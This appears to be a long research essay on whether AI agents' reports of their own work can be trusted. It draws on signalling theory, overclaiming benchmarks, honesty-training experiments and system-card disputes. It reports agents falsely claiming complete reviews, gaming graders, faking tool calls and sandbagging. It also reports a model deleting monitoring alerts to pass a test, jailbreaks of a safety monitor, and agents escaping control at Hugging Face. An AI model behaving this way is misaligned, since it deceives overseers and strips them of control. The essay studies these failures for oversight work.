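Most cases lie between these, and Crawford and Sobel (1982) analyzed them in *Strategic Information Transmission*. Suppose an agent has reviewed some share of the files, with every share equally likely beforehand, and wants the overseer to believe the share is 12 percentage points higher than it is. A precise figure cannot stay credible, because if the overseer learns to subtract 12 points, the agent gains by adding 24, and so on.

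A vague report can remain credible because the only available exaggeration would overshoot what the agent wants the overseer to believe. In the standard version of the model, the most informative stable arrangement at this level of bias has two messages, "less than 26%" and "more than 26%". The overseer takes the midpoint of whichever range the agent names, 13% or 63%. An agent that reviewed 20% would like the overseer to believe 32%. Since 32 is closer to 13 than to 63, the agent does best by truthfully choosing the lower message. With a bias of one point, the agent can credibly distinguish up to seven ranges. At 25 points or more, a single range covers every possible value, so the report conveys no information.

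So a report that is only cheap talk conveys less information as the two sides' interests diverge. Farrell and Rabin add that ignoring cheap talk is always consistent with rational behaviour, though they consider doing so absurd when the speaker has no motive to lie.

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave almost exactly this game to eight language models. The models typically stated the true number plus their bias rather than a vague range, so anyone who knew the bias could subtract it and recover the truth. Telling them to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. When the researchers told the reasoning models how many ranges to use, those models often named the correct one, which shows that some of them could play the strategic version even though they didn't do so unprompted.

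This result is mildly encouraging, but an overseer can't do much with it. The researchers set the bias in the game, but nobody knows the bias of a coding agent in ordinary use. A report like "I ran the scan" also contains no number that an overseer could adjust for bias.

Stated rewards don't reliably predict false reports either. Zhang, Febbo and Saini (2026), in *Language–Action Decoupling*, simulated a firm in which AI traders reported their positions to a manager who could not see them. Traders misreported in 23 of 1,200 decisions when a false report could not affect their budgets, and in 4 when the manager divided the money according to the reports. The experiment used one older model and produced too few false reports to show much about incentives. But in OverclaimBench, where the prompt offered no reward, agents made false claims in more than half of their incomplete reviews.

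The theory therefore fits an AI agent only in part. Its central assumption holds, since an agent can write "I read all 240 proofs" just as easily whether or not it is true. The theory also assumes that the speaker knows the truth, which is reasonable when an agent reports that a scan ran but much less so when it reports that the code works. Kaddour and colleagues found that models reviewing finished code estimated its chance of success at 61–77% on average, but only 22–35% of it succeeded. Finally, the theory assumes that the speaker chooses each message to serve a known goal. An overseer who can't rely on that has to measure how often claims about similar work are false.

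### Facts an agent can prove

A listener can infer much more from silence when the speaker can hide facts but cannot invent them. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller with a closed box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and may say nothing, but anything on the label must be true. Buyers take a label reading "at least six apples" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, they take a box with no label to be empty. Since buyers assume the worst about whatever the seller leaves out, the seller does best by disclosing everything.

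Milgrom reached the same result in his model of a salesman, using what he called essentially the same argument as Grossman's. He said explicitly that the result requires the buyer to be able to detect that the salesman is withholding something.

Suppose an agent's harness produces a coverage record that the agent can attach to its report or leave out, but cannot alter. An agent that had scanned all 60 files would attach it. An overseer who received a report without the record could assume that the scan was missing or incomplete, even though the agent had not said so.

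An ordinary written report doesn't meet these conditions. The agent can invent facts, for example by typing scanner output that no scanner produced. The overseer also can't easily detect withholding, because even honest reports leave out most of what the agent did. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, so the buyer should assume that every unreported fact is no better than the worst reported one. An overseer can sensibly read an agent's short summary the same way, provided that the facts in it are genuine.

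Overseers can learn more from what a report omits if they decide in advance what it must contain. If the agent has to fill in the number of files it skipped, a blank is easy to notice, whereas a free-form summary that leaves out the number just looks brief.

Real reports fall somewhere between cheap talk and provable disclosure, which *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, a later economics paper, describes as the extremes of a continuum. *Verification Required* (2026) models a case between these extremes, in which one AI model sends another some claims that the receiver can check and some that it can't. The sender is penalized if a perfect check contradicts one of its claims, which makes an outright lie less attractive than leaving the matter out. A company that punishes only false statements should expect the same shift from overclaims to omissions, unless it also treats a missing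 answer as a failed check.

### Why require a report at all

A report can be useful before anyone believes it because it gives an auditor something to test. A company therefore has reason to collect claims of completeness even if such a claim raises an overseer's confidence only from 32% to 47%.

If an agent reports only "all checks passed", an auditor can do little except redo the work. The auditor can check more if the agent reports "ran scanner version 4.1 on the release folder at revision 7c2e; 60 files scanned, none skipped, no findings", followed by the command and its full output. The auditor might then find that the log contains no such command, that the company is about to publish a different revision, or that the folder holds 63 files. Grossman draws a similar contrast between a doctor who claims to be the best in the world and one who names a medical school and class rank.

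The details in a report add little until someone tests them. A person who writes a detailed account of a scan has spent some effort on it, but a language model can produce a plausible one in seconds. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) makes the related point that the appearance of competence can weaken even the costly signals an AI system sends. Some of the false reports in OverclaimBench included details as specific as the number of files read.

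A claim deserves much more trust once it has passed a good test. Suppose an auditor's test catches nine in ten false claims of completeness and never rejects a true one. Of the 409 false claims in OverclaimBench, about 41 would pass, along with up to 366 true ones. A claim that passed would then be true up to 90% of the time, compared with 47% for an untested claim.

Asking for a report can also change the work. When Kaddour and colleagues asked reviewers to find and report problems instead of only judging whether code was correct, the average review grew from 12.7 steps to 23.4. In one case, the standard reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of success, but the fix failed. The reviewer looking for bugs had given it 25% after tracing the new field further and noticing that a later function would drop it from the output. A required entry for "files skipped" might similarly prompt an agent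 to count them, but a request alone does not ensure a complete review. The OverclaimBench prompts asked agents to describe how they had scoped their reviews, and two-thirds of the reviews were still incomplete.

Finally, a report helps settle who was responsible. If the agent wrote "40 of 60 files scanned" and a manager published the release anyway, the manager knowingly accepted the risk. If it falsely wrote "60 of 60", the company can ask who supplied the agent and who decided not to check. Grossman's other solution for quality that a seller can't prove was the warranty. A buyer can't easily verify how well a car is built but can tell when it breaks down, so the seller can guarantee against breakdowns. An agent has no money to pay claims, so any guarantee has to come from the company that sells or operates it.

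## Why do agents misreport, and can training make them honest?

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. An agent attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a program, a person or another model. Most explanations of false reports start from the fact that the grader often sees only part of what happened.

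Researchers have proposed four causes of misreporting: graders that reward the appearance of success, a single reward for a whole run, training tasks so easy that they don't separate doing the work from claiming it, and subagents whose claims nobody checks. Experiments have tested only part of the first. The other three are conjecture, although some of the conditions they describe have occurred in recorded cases.

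### Graders that reward apparent success

If a hypothetical grader accepts 90% of reports that claim a complete review and 30% of reports that admit a gap, an agent that skipped some files triples its chance of a reward by lying. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI gave this kind of explanation for its o3 model, concluding that o3 misreported what it had done because its graders rewarded attempts that merely looked successful. OpenAI's diagnosis deserves weight because the company knows how it trained o3, but a diagnosis made after the fact is weaker evidence than an experiment.

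There is better evidence that training against a grader can teach a model to persuade it. Smyth and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues (2025), who found that training on human feedback can make models better at convincing evaluators without making them correspondingly more correct. Yang and colleagues describe a similar case in Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict what an agent's tools would return. A judge model scored its predictions, and Qwen-AgentWorld began adding assurances of success to them as its scores rose without any gain in accuracy.

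*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's honesty depends on what it believes graders reward. The researchers used versions of o3 saved early and late in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained copies on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts about what the grader wanted, because a model that was simply told might have disbelieved the statement or recognised a test. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and another learned the reverse.

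Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the work only by breaking the promise. The late version broke it 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the rates were 40% and 24%, so the difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The results were similar in a second task, where the model had to put false figures in a regulatory report to succeed.

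Højmark and colleagues also tested whether the late version had simply become more responsive to whatever it read about anyone's wishes. They taught other copies that different authorities had conflicting preferences about trivial points of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, leadership and an invented EU law, while their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. In a separate post on its alignment blog, OpenAI also found that o3 reasoned more about how its tasks were rewarded and graded over the course of some training of this kind.

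These results are strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make honesty depend on beliefs about grading. They don't establish that this is why agents claim to have read files they never opened, because breaking a promise differs from overstating a review, and the experiment used unfinished versions of one model. But the late version already behaved by default as though finishing the task was what counted, since it broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as after learning that the grader rewarded completion.

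### When a false report costs nothing

Training can also fail to teach honesty because the grader doesn't check the report. *EnvOpt* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that build practice tasks for training smaller models. One task asked a model to deliver audio clips by an authorised route and report accurately on the delivery.

In two recorded attempts, the model tried to send the clips to a download tray before it had permission, and the tool blocked it. It apologised for the error in one attempt, but in the other it falsely said that it had prepared and delivered the clips. Both times it later got permission and delivered them to an approved place, and both attempts earned full reward. The scoring program checked the choice of clips, the delivery receipt and the final state of the system, but not the conversation, so the false statement didn't lower the reward.

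The false statement earned no extra reward either, but it might still spread because of how training compares rewards. In the method that Huang and colleagues used, the model makes eight attempts at each task and learns from the differences in their rewards. Suppose four attempts succeed and earn 1, while four fail and earn 0. The average is 0.5, so each success is 0.5 above it. If one successful attempt contains a false report, training encourages that report exactly as much as it encourages the honest reports in the other three. If the grader had scored the report separately, it could have discouraged the false one while still crediting the delivery.

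If all eight attempts succeed, none scores above the average and the agent learns nothing from them. The recorded attempts at the audio task all earned full reward, so training probably left the false report uncorrected rather than reinforcing it. The case therefore shows a blind spot in a grader, but Huang and colleagues did not test whether that blind spot produces dishonest agents.

Smyth and colleagues also say that a single reward for a whole run does not inherently favour overclaiming, though it would if lying saved work or impressed the grader. Dividing the reward among individual steps does not solve the problem by itself, because a grader that sees only the agent's descriptions of those steps cannot detect a false report. A grader that reads the whole transcript can penalise a false report even if it gives only one score.

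A third possibility is that the graders were adequate but the training tasks were too easy. If every practice review had ten short files, an agent would read them all and truthfully say so. An agent that had learned to finish reviews would then behave exactly like one that had learned to write reports that sound finished. The difference would appear only when an agent had to review 519 documents. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a model learns a goal that leads to the intended behaviour in training but not elsewhere.

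This would explain why simpler sets of files did not reliably produce overclaims in OverclaimBench. Smyth and colleagues also cite a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that cheating was concentrated in its hardest tasks. But a grader that rewards apparent success would produce the same pattern, since an agent gains more from a false claim when the real work is long. Separating the two explanations would require a training experiment, such as comparing a model whose practice tasks included long, tedious reviews with one that practised only on short ones. Smyth and colleagues trained no models and present both explanations as possible.

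### Claims that pass up from subagents

When Smyth and colleagues required agents to use subagents, false claims of a full review fell from 207 to 98 in 600 runs. Reviews that left a gap unmentioned rose from 69 to 85, and admissions of a gap fell from 66 to 12. One plausible reason is that the main agent often didn't know about the gap. Subagents return condensed summaries, as Yang and colleagues point out, so a main agent that gives one of them 50 files may receive the findings without learning that some files were never opened.

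The experiment can't confirm this, because the researchers compared the final report with everything the main agent and its subagents had read, and did not trace which claims came from a subagent. A main agent might instead have known of the gap and left it out, in which case training it to be honest would help. If it didn't know, that training wouldn't help, and the subagents would need to be made to return a list of the files they opened.

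### Teaching a model to admit its mistakes

If training helped to create the problem, different training might reduce it. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tried a cheap method called self-report fine-tuning. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a set of chosen examples. Theirs were simple:

1. They used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to generate 385 school-level questions in 12 subjects, each with a correct and an incorrect answer.
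2. They turned each question into two short conversations, making 770 in total. The model answers correctly in one and incorrectly in the other.
3. In both conversations, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model honestly says yes or no.
4. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on both of the model's turns, so that it learned to give some wrong answers as well as to admit them afterwards.

None of these examples involved tools, long tasks or secrets. The researchers then tested whether the habit of admitting a wrong answer carried over to a situation with all three. They gave the model one of four tasks, lasting 20 to 150 turns, along with a hidden objective and an instruction to keep it confidential. In one, the model had to book flights for conference visitors while secretly using only one airline, which was far more expensive. Afterwards, they asked the model to choose between a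 statement that it had hidden goals and a statement that it did not.

Ordinary GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden objective, while the fine-tuned model nearly always admitted it. The fine-tuned model's F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives admitted with the share of admissions that were true, averaged 0.98 out of 1, compared with 0 for the original. When it had no hidden objective, it falsely admitted to one in at most 1% of cases. Under further questioning, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task, while the original revealed none. Supplying a harmless cover story did not change how much detail was recovered in three of the four tasks.

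An admission from this model has a likelihood ratio of roughly 100 by the measure used for ordinary reports, and a denial becomes informative too.

The fine-tuned model reported what it had been instructed to do, whether or not it had done it. It completed its hidden objective between 45% and 100% of the time, depending on the task, but Li and colleagues scored its answers only against the instructions. A company that orders a password scan already knows what the instruction was and wants to know whether the agent followed it, which these tests did not measure.

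The training was less effective when the errors were not the model's own. In one version, Li and colleagues supplied the wrong answers and trained the model only to admit them. That model later revealed no details of its hidden objectives on any task. The original model could already judge such answers honestly 99% of the time, so the training had little dishonesty to correct. The effect partly returned when the researchers instructed the model to give the false answers, which made the errors more like its own. If the same holds for reports of safety checks, developers will need training examples from the long, dull jobs where agents overclaim. Teaching an agent to admit that it got a geography question wrong might do little if it would have admitted the error anyway.

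In another version, the researchers used hard questions that the model consistently got wrong while apparently believing its answers. Training the model to say what it believed preserved much of the later honesty, but training it to say what was true mostly removed that honesty. This makes sense if honesty means matching words to beliefs, but it limits what honesty training can repair. An agent that sees a reassuring summary from an error checker, wrongly concludes that the code is clean and says so is already honest in this sense, and needs to read the output more carefully.

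Fine-tuning also made the model less likely to follow a developer's instruction when it conflicted with a user's, reducing the rate from 72% to 61%. Since admitting a hidden objective meant disobeying an instruction to keep it secret, some of the apparent honesty may have come from weaker obedience. Li and colleagues think this contributed but was unlikely to be the main cause. They also acknowledge that a secret supplied in a prompt is an easy test, and that a model might behave quite differently when hiding a goal it had acquired in training.

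### A tool for reporting misbehaviour

Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained agents to call a reporting tool during the task whenever they covertly misbehaved, instead of waiting for questions. OpenAI published the paper, *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, on its alignment blog in March.

The training examples came from 45 artificial settings in which the agent had instructions to pursue a hidden side task alongside the user's task. A labeller who knew about the side task marked the tool calls that served it, and the researchers inserted a call to the reporting tool next to each one. They fine-tuned each model on about 400 pairs of these transcripts, then tested it in 15 new settings, where the runs were typically about twice as long.

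The rate of misbehaviour that succeeded without detection fell from 56% to 6% for GPT-4.1, from 33% to 14% for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, and from 41% to 9% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agents almost never called the tool when they had done nothing wrong. Training on instructed misbehaviour also improved reporting when nobody had told the agent to misbehave, which matters because a developer can't write training examples for every fault.

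As with self-report fine-tuning, the agents remained just as willing to misbehave, but they reported it more often. Lee and colleagues also found that repeatedly rewriting an agent's instructions to defeat the training could reduce the number of reports. Combining the tool with a separate monitoring model gave the best protection.

The method may be harder to apply to skipped checks. Lee and colleagues could attach a report to each act of misbehaviour because each act was a tool call. An agent that never opens the last 20 files makes no tool call when it skips them, so it has no obvious moment to report itself. A company could ask for the report at the end of the job, when the agent has to account for every required file, but that would be a different behaviour from the one they trained. An agent might also skip files without registering that it is doing anything wrong.

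### The record since o3

OpenAI has tried similar training on models it released. Smyth and colleagues report that, after o3, the company trained models on tasks they could not complete and rewarded them for admitting failure. OpenAI described this work in the GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025.

The later GPT-5.6 models still did badly on OverclaimBench. The three versions left 219 reviews incomplete. They falsely claimed a full review in 106 of these (48.4%), did not mention the gap in 99, and admitted it in 14, so 93.6% of the incomplete reviews were misleading.

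This record shows that the training did not give later OpenAI models a general habit of admitting unfinished work, though it doesn't show that the training failed at its intended purpose. Smyth and colleagues did not test o3, so its rate might have been higher, lower or the same. They also had no version of GPT-5.6 without the honesty training for comparison. OpenAI made many other changes between the two models, and later reinforcement learning could have undone an earlier improvement.

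The tasks also differed: OpenAI trained models to admit that a job was impossible, while every OverclaimBench review was possible. An agent that can't find a file runs into an obstacle it can report, often with an error message, but nothing similar prompts a report from an agent that simply stops after 150 of 240 proofs. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, where a requested document did not exist, GPT-5 labelled its substitute files honestly every time. This is consistent with the training having worked in situations similar to those it covered, but not much beyond them, although GPT-5's behaviour may have had other causes.

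In incomplete reviews, the GPT-5.6 models made explicit false claims slightly less often than the other nine models (48% compared with 55%), but left the gap unmentioned more often (45% compared with 21%). Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding only the absence of false claims favours omission, and these figures look like what such a reward would produce. But Grok-4.6, from a different developer, left the gap unmentioned even more often, and nobody outside the companies knows how either developer scored its models' reports.

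Smyth and colleagues doubt that a narrow correction can solve the problem while the rest of training still pushes agents to make tasks look complete. They cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found that standard safety training removed a broader kind of misbehaviour in chat-like tests but not when the model worked as an agent. Although the two groups studied different behaviour, both sets of results suggest that a developer can't infer from a model's honesty in conversation that it will report honestly on its work as an agent.

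### Could the agent lie in its confession too?

An agent that can deceive people about its work can presumably also deceive them about its honesty, so asking it to confess only adds another self-attested statement.

The experiments refute the strongest version of this objection. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 denied its hidden objectives every time, and afterwards it nearly always admitted them. Training changed what the model tended to do, but nothing suggests that it removed the ability to lie. A weaker version of the objection still stands, because neither experiment can show that a model with a stronger reason to conceal something would behave the same way.

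The best argument for training agents to report honestly is that developers may find honest reporting easier to reward than good work. For example, a grader must know which proofs are wrong to reward a good proof review, but it needs only a record of the files the agent opened to reward an honest statement about which proofs the agent read. The grader can also reward an honest report of a failed job, so an agent that can't do the work can still score well on the report. Lee and colleagues make a related argument for their reporting tool. They say that calling it is a small, specific action that doesn't change the model's goals, and describe it as "likely easier to robustly instill than alignment".

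Developers can already build tasks on this principle. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) released a task on reporting test results honestly. The easy way to look finished breaks one of the task's requirements, and only the record shows the violation. An agent that runs out of time gets three more turns to write its report, so it can still say that it did not finish.

Yang and colleagues propose a way to score agents' reports on their own work without encouraging omission. A grader would compare three accounts of the same work: one that overstates it, one that describes it accurately and one so hedged that it withholds what the agent achieved. All three would receive the same credit for the task, but only the accurate account would receive full credit for reporting. For example, an agent that updated six of seven buttons should claim the six and say that it did not update the seventh. Yang and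 colleagues say it is untested whether training on this kind of score improves honesty without slowing the work.

The reply is much weaker for claims about results. Most of the inaccurate claims in the collection by Yang and colleagues overstated what the work had achieved, and checking a claim like "the plug-in will start normally" can be as hard as testing the plug-in. Honest reporting is easy to reward mainly when the claim is about a recorded action. Many required checks involve claims of this kind, such as whether a scanner ran and how many files it opened.

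Even then, the training depends on an accurate grader and an accurate record. Yang and colleagues' detector missed about 13% of the unfaithful claims, and they warn that agents trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it. An agent might also try to change the record. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to game a test. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls, and some of the agents had expected the scorer to read their transcripts.

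In Højmark and colleagues' results, the late version of o3 kept its promise 91% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who saw only those runs might have concluded that the model was fairly honest, but the other copy broke the same promise in 87% of its runs. Better grading cannot remove this difficulty, because a model that aims to be honest and one that aims to satisfy the grader can earn the same rewards throughout training. The developer can't tell from the rewards alone which one the training has produced, and the second kind may report honestly only while it expects someone to check.

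## What do model cards and developers' own safety reports certify?

When a developer reports on its own model, it chooses the tests, runs them and writes the report. It also usually wants to release the model. Readers get the report without the records behind it.

These accounts grew out of the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). A model card is a short, standard document that accompanies a trained model and describes what the model is for, how its makers tested it and how well it works for different groups of people. Mitchell and colleagues wanted users and policymakers to be able to compare models on fairness as well as accuracy. They acknowledged that a card's reliability depends on the people who write it.

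The developers of the most capable models now publish system cards, which are longer than model cards and also cover the product and safeguards around the model. A system card typically reports tests for dangerous abilities and attempts to break the safeguards, and sometimes how often the model falsely claims to have completed a task. Neither kind of card is a certificate in the ordinary sense, because no outside body issues it or can withdraw it.

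### One safety claim, taken apart

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) accompanied the February 2026 release of a coding agent. The agent was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, meaning that it might remove existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of misuse. Outsiders can check some of the evidence for that conclusion much more easily than the rest.

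Outsiders can come closest to repeating the result on CVE-Bench, a public set of tasks in which a model must find and exploit real flaws in web applications. OpenAI reported a score of 90%, compared with 87% for the previous model. It disclosed that it used version 1.0 of the benchmark, allowed three attempts at each task and gave the model no access to the applications' source code. But it ran only 34 of the 40 tasks, because it had trouble adapting the others, and did not list the six it left out. Outsiders would also be testing a different system, because the product on sale sends some risky requests to a less capable model. A lower score might therefore reflect the safeguards and not the model's ability.

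Checking the Cyber Range results requires private access. The tests use simulated computer networks that OpenAI built itself, and a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 scenarios.

Even someone with the networks would need the transcripts to interpret a pass. In one scenario, the model had to break in without setting off too many alarms. It set them off, found a key in a log, used the key to enter the monitoring system and deleted the alerts. OpenAI fixed the flaw, and the model then failed the scenario. In another, the model took a password from a logging service instead of breaking the faulty encryption, then solved the problem as intended once OpenAI had closed that route. OpenAI disclosed both episodes, but a reader of a bare "pass" could not have detected either. (Developers could run such tests inside secure hardware, which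 might let outsiders confirm what ran without seeing the test itself.)

The safeguard tests have a different weakness, which is that OpenAI ran them on earlier models, ending with GPT-5.2-Codex. Testers spent 3,526 hours attacking OpenAI's monitor, a second model that reads requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. They found six universal jailbreaks (attack methods that got forbidden answers to all six test requests) and 132 dangerous exchanges that the monitor had let through. OpenAI also changed the monitor's settings during the tests and later revised its policy on what to block. It expected the new model to make little difference to the results, and that may be right. Still, the "deployed and healthy" report had the same gap, because its health check was real but covered an older version.

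OpenAI itself judged that this evidence justifies the word "sufficiently". Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's own leaders, reached the finding with the help of an internal Safeguards Report. The system card publicly summarises that report but leaves out details that could help attackers. Security is a good reason to withhold them, but readers can inspect only the several inputs that were published and must take the conclusion on trust.

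### What the outside testers checked

Four outside organisations tested GPT-5.3-Codex, and their findings are the part of the card that depends least on OpenAI.

Irregular, a security company, ran its own hacking challenges on what OpenAI calls a "near-final, representative version" of its model. The model succeeded in 86% of attempts at simulated network attacks and 53% of attempts to evade detection. It solved none of the harder challenges, which required planning and carrying out a multi-stage attack.

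Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also had access to a near-final version of the model. It scored the model's ability to sabotage AI research when told to at 0.88 out of 1, up from 0.75 for GPT-5.2. Apollo found little covert deception, but the model sometimes deliberately did badly on knowledge tests, and in some cases it reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding limits on its release.

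Two government bodies also had early access. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used the model to find new flaws in real software. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute a version with the monitor on and a set of forbidden requests. The institute's staff took about ten hours to write a single-message jailbreak, which scored 77.8% on those requests with up to 200 tries at each.

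That result complicates one of OpenAI's reassurances. The company had said its own testing showed that getting past the monitor required a "high level of effort", and its testers spent 1,375 hours finding six universal jailbreaks, about 229 hours each. The British team needed about ten hours. The two tests had different success criteria, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. OpenAI also noted in the card that skilled groups had succeeded faster than unskilled ones. But a reader who saw only OpenAI's figure would have overestimated how much work a capable attacker needs.

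Outside testing is worth much less if the developer controls what readers learn about it. OpenAI summarizes the testers' findings in the card but does not say there whether the testers approved the wording, could publish their full results, or had asked for access they did not get. It did include some unflattering findings, including the British jailbreak. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades developers' safety practices, lists "strong external testing" among OpenAI's strengths, so the card probably reflects better practice than most.

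The testers measured what the model could do and how well its safeguards held up. According to the card, none of them examined whether OpenAI had followed its own safety rules.

### How much developers leave out

Most model cards contain far less than this one. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) examined 32,111 cards on Hugging Face and found that developers filled in the section on training most often and those on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often.

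A smaller and later study found a similar pattern. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) scored 100 Hugging Face cards on how fully they covered 11 subjects. More than 90% gave the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 60% described uses for which the model was unsuitable, and only about 20% addressed interpretability, or how people could understand the model's decisions. These counts measure whether a subject appears, not whether the information is true, so a card with invented test results could score full marks.

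The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores major developers from 0 to 100 on how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average of 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 in the first edition in 2023. The fall overstates the change in disclosure, because the 2025 edition added new questions and rated some companies for the first time. But it shows that developers' disclosures had not kept up with the index's criteria.

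Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored highest. AI21 Labs rose from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle, and the researchers suggest that these companies have a reason to avoid a low score but little reason to seek a high one. Companies that prepared their own transparency reports and engaged more with the researchers also scored considerably higher, so part of the score reflects effort spent on the index.

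### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A system card may also be the only public evidence that a developer carried out checks it had promised. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The act also forbids them from making misleading statements about their compliance.

The first public test came within weeks, when the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

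OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and commits the company to safeguards for each one. For a model with High cybersecurity capability, these include safeguards "against misalignment" before large-scale use inside the company. They protect against harmful actions by the model itself, such as deceiving staff or sabotaging research.

Both sides largely agree on what OpenAI did. It had been monitoring its employees' use of its coding agents for five months, but only by reviewing the activity afterwards. OpenAI wrote in the system card that this monitoring could not prevent harm in a way adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal use. If the requirement applied, OpenAI's monitoring did not meet it by its own account.

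OpenAI replied that the requirement did not apply. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack over many steps without human direction. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability.

The Midas Project has the better case on the wording, though not an overwhelming one. The framework's list of required safeguards contains no condition about autonomy. The phrase OpenAI relies on, "in conjunction with", comes from the neighbouring column, which describes the risk. In OpenAI's favour, a separate table calls for a misalignment report when a model combines long-range autonomy with High capability in any field. That rule would be partly redundant if High cybersecurity capability already required the safeguards by itself.

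Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the documents and said they didn't look ambiguous to him. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis from before the dispute, had said that High cybersecurity capability "probably" triggers misalignment safeguards, so a careful reader with no stake in the release had seen some doubt. The bigger problem is that OpenAI interpreted its own rule in its own favour, in the same document that announced the release.

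Even on OpenAI's reading, the model had to lack long-range autonomy, and OpenAI said it had no robust test for that. It relied instead on substitute benchmarks and the judgement of its own experts. The card's other evidence is mixed. CAISI saw the model keep making progress on hard tasks for tens of hours, and OpenAI described the Cyber Range results as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model failed all of Irregular's multi-stage challenges, which supports OpenAI's view. An outsider can't determine from what OpenAI published whether the model had long-range autonomy.

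Nolan reported that OpenAI was "confident" it had complied with the law. The attorney general's office, which enforces SB 53, would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

### Further disputes in 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second rulebook, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and Europe. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over a model. It has three numbered risk tiers for each of these except manipulation, where the approach is still exploratory.

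The Midas Project then accused OpenAI of not using the tiers. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, confirmed that OpenAI had assigned no tiers in the system cards for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had instead assessed those models under its older Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project pointed out that this framework has no category for loss of control. OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied with the law, and that the new document explains how its existing practices meet the law's requirements.

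OpenAI may have a defence in the text, because it promised to use risk tiers only "where appropriate and practicable" and described most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. That defence is weakest for cyberattacks. OpenAI had already rated Astra "critical" under the older framework, which defines that level in almost the same words as the new framework's third tier, so it had done most of the work of assigning a tier. Readers had no similar rating for loss of control, even though OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems only weeks earlier.

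*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several disputes at other companies. Gallagher wrote it for the Midas Project, so it is a complainant's account.

One question is which version Google tested. In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a hard reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after a material increase in performance. When asked about these evaluations, the company pointed to its tests of Gemini 3 Pro, then said more tests had confirmed the update was safe. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on that newer model.

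A developer may also decide that its safety rule does not cover a particular model. xAI published a rule against releasing any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on that test, and said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

The developer usually makes the final judgment on these arguments, and it has a lot to lose. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's safety policy, on the pressure under its old rules "to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because a different finding could have forced the company to slow down. Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds.

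California has since sued OpenAI over its safety assurances, as Barmann (2026) reported on November 16 in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*. The case concerns the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran such experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while it missed weeks of signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

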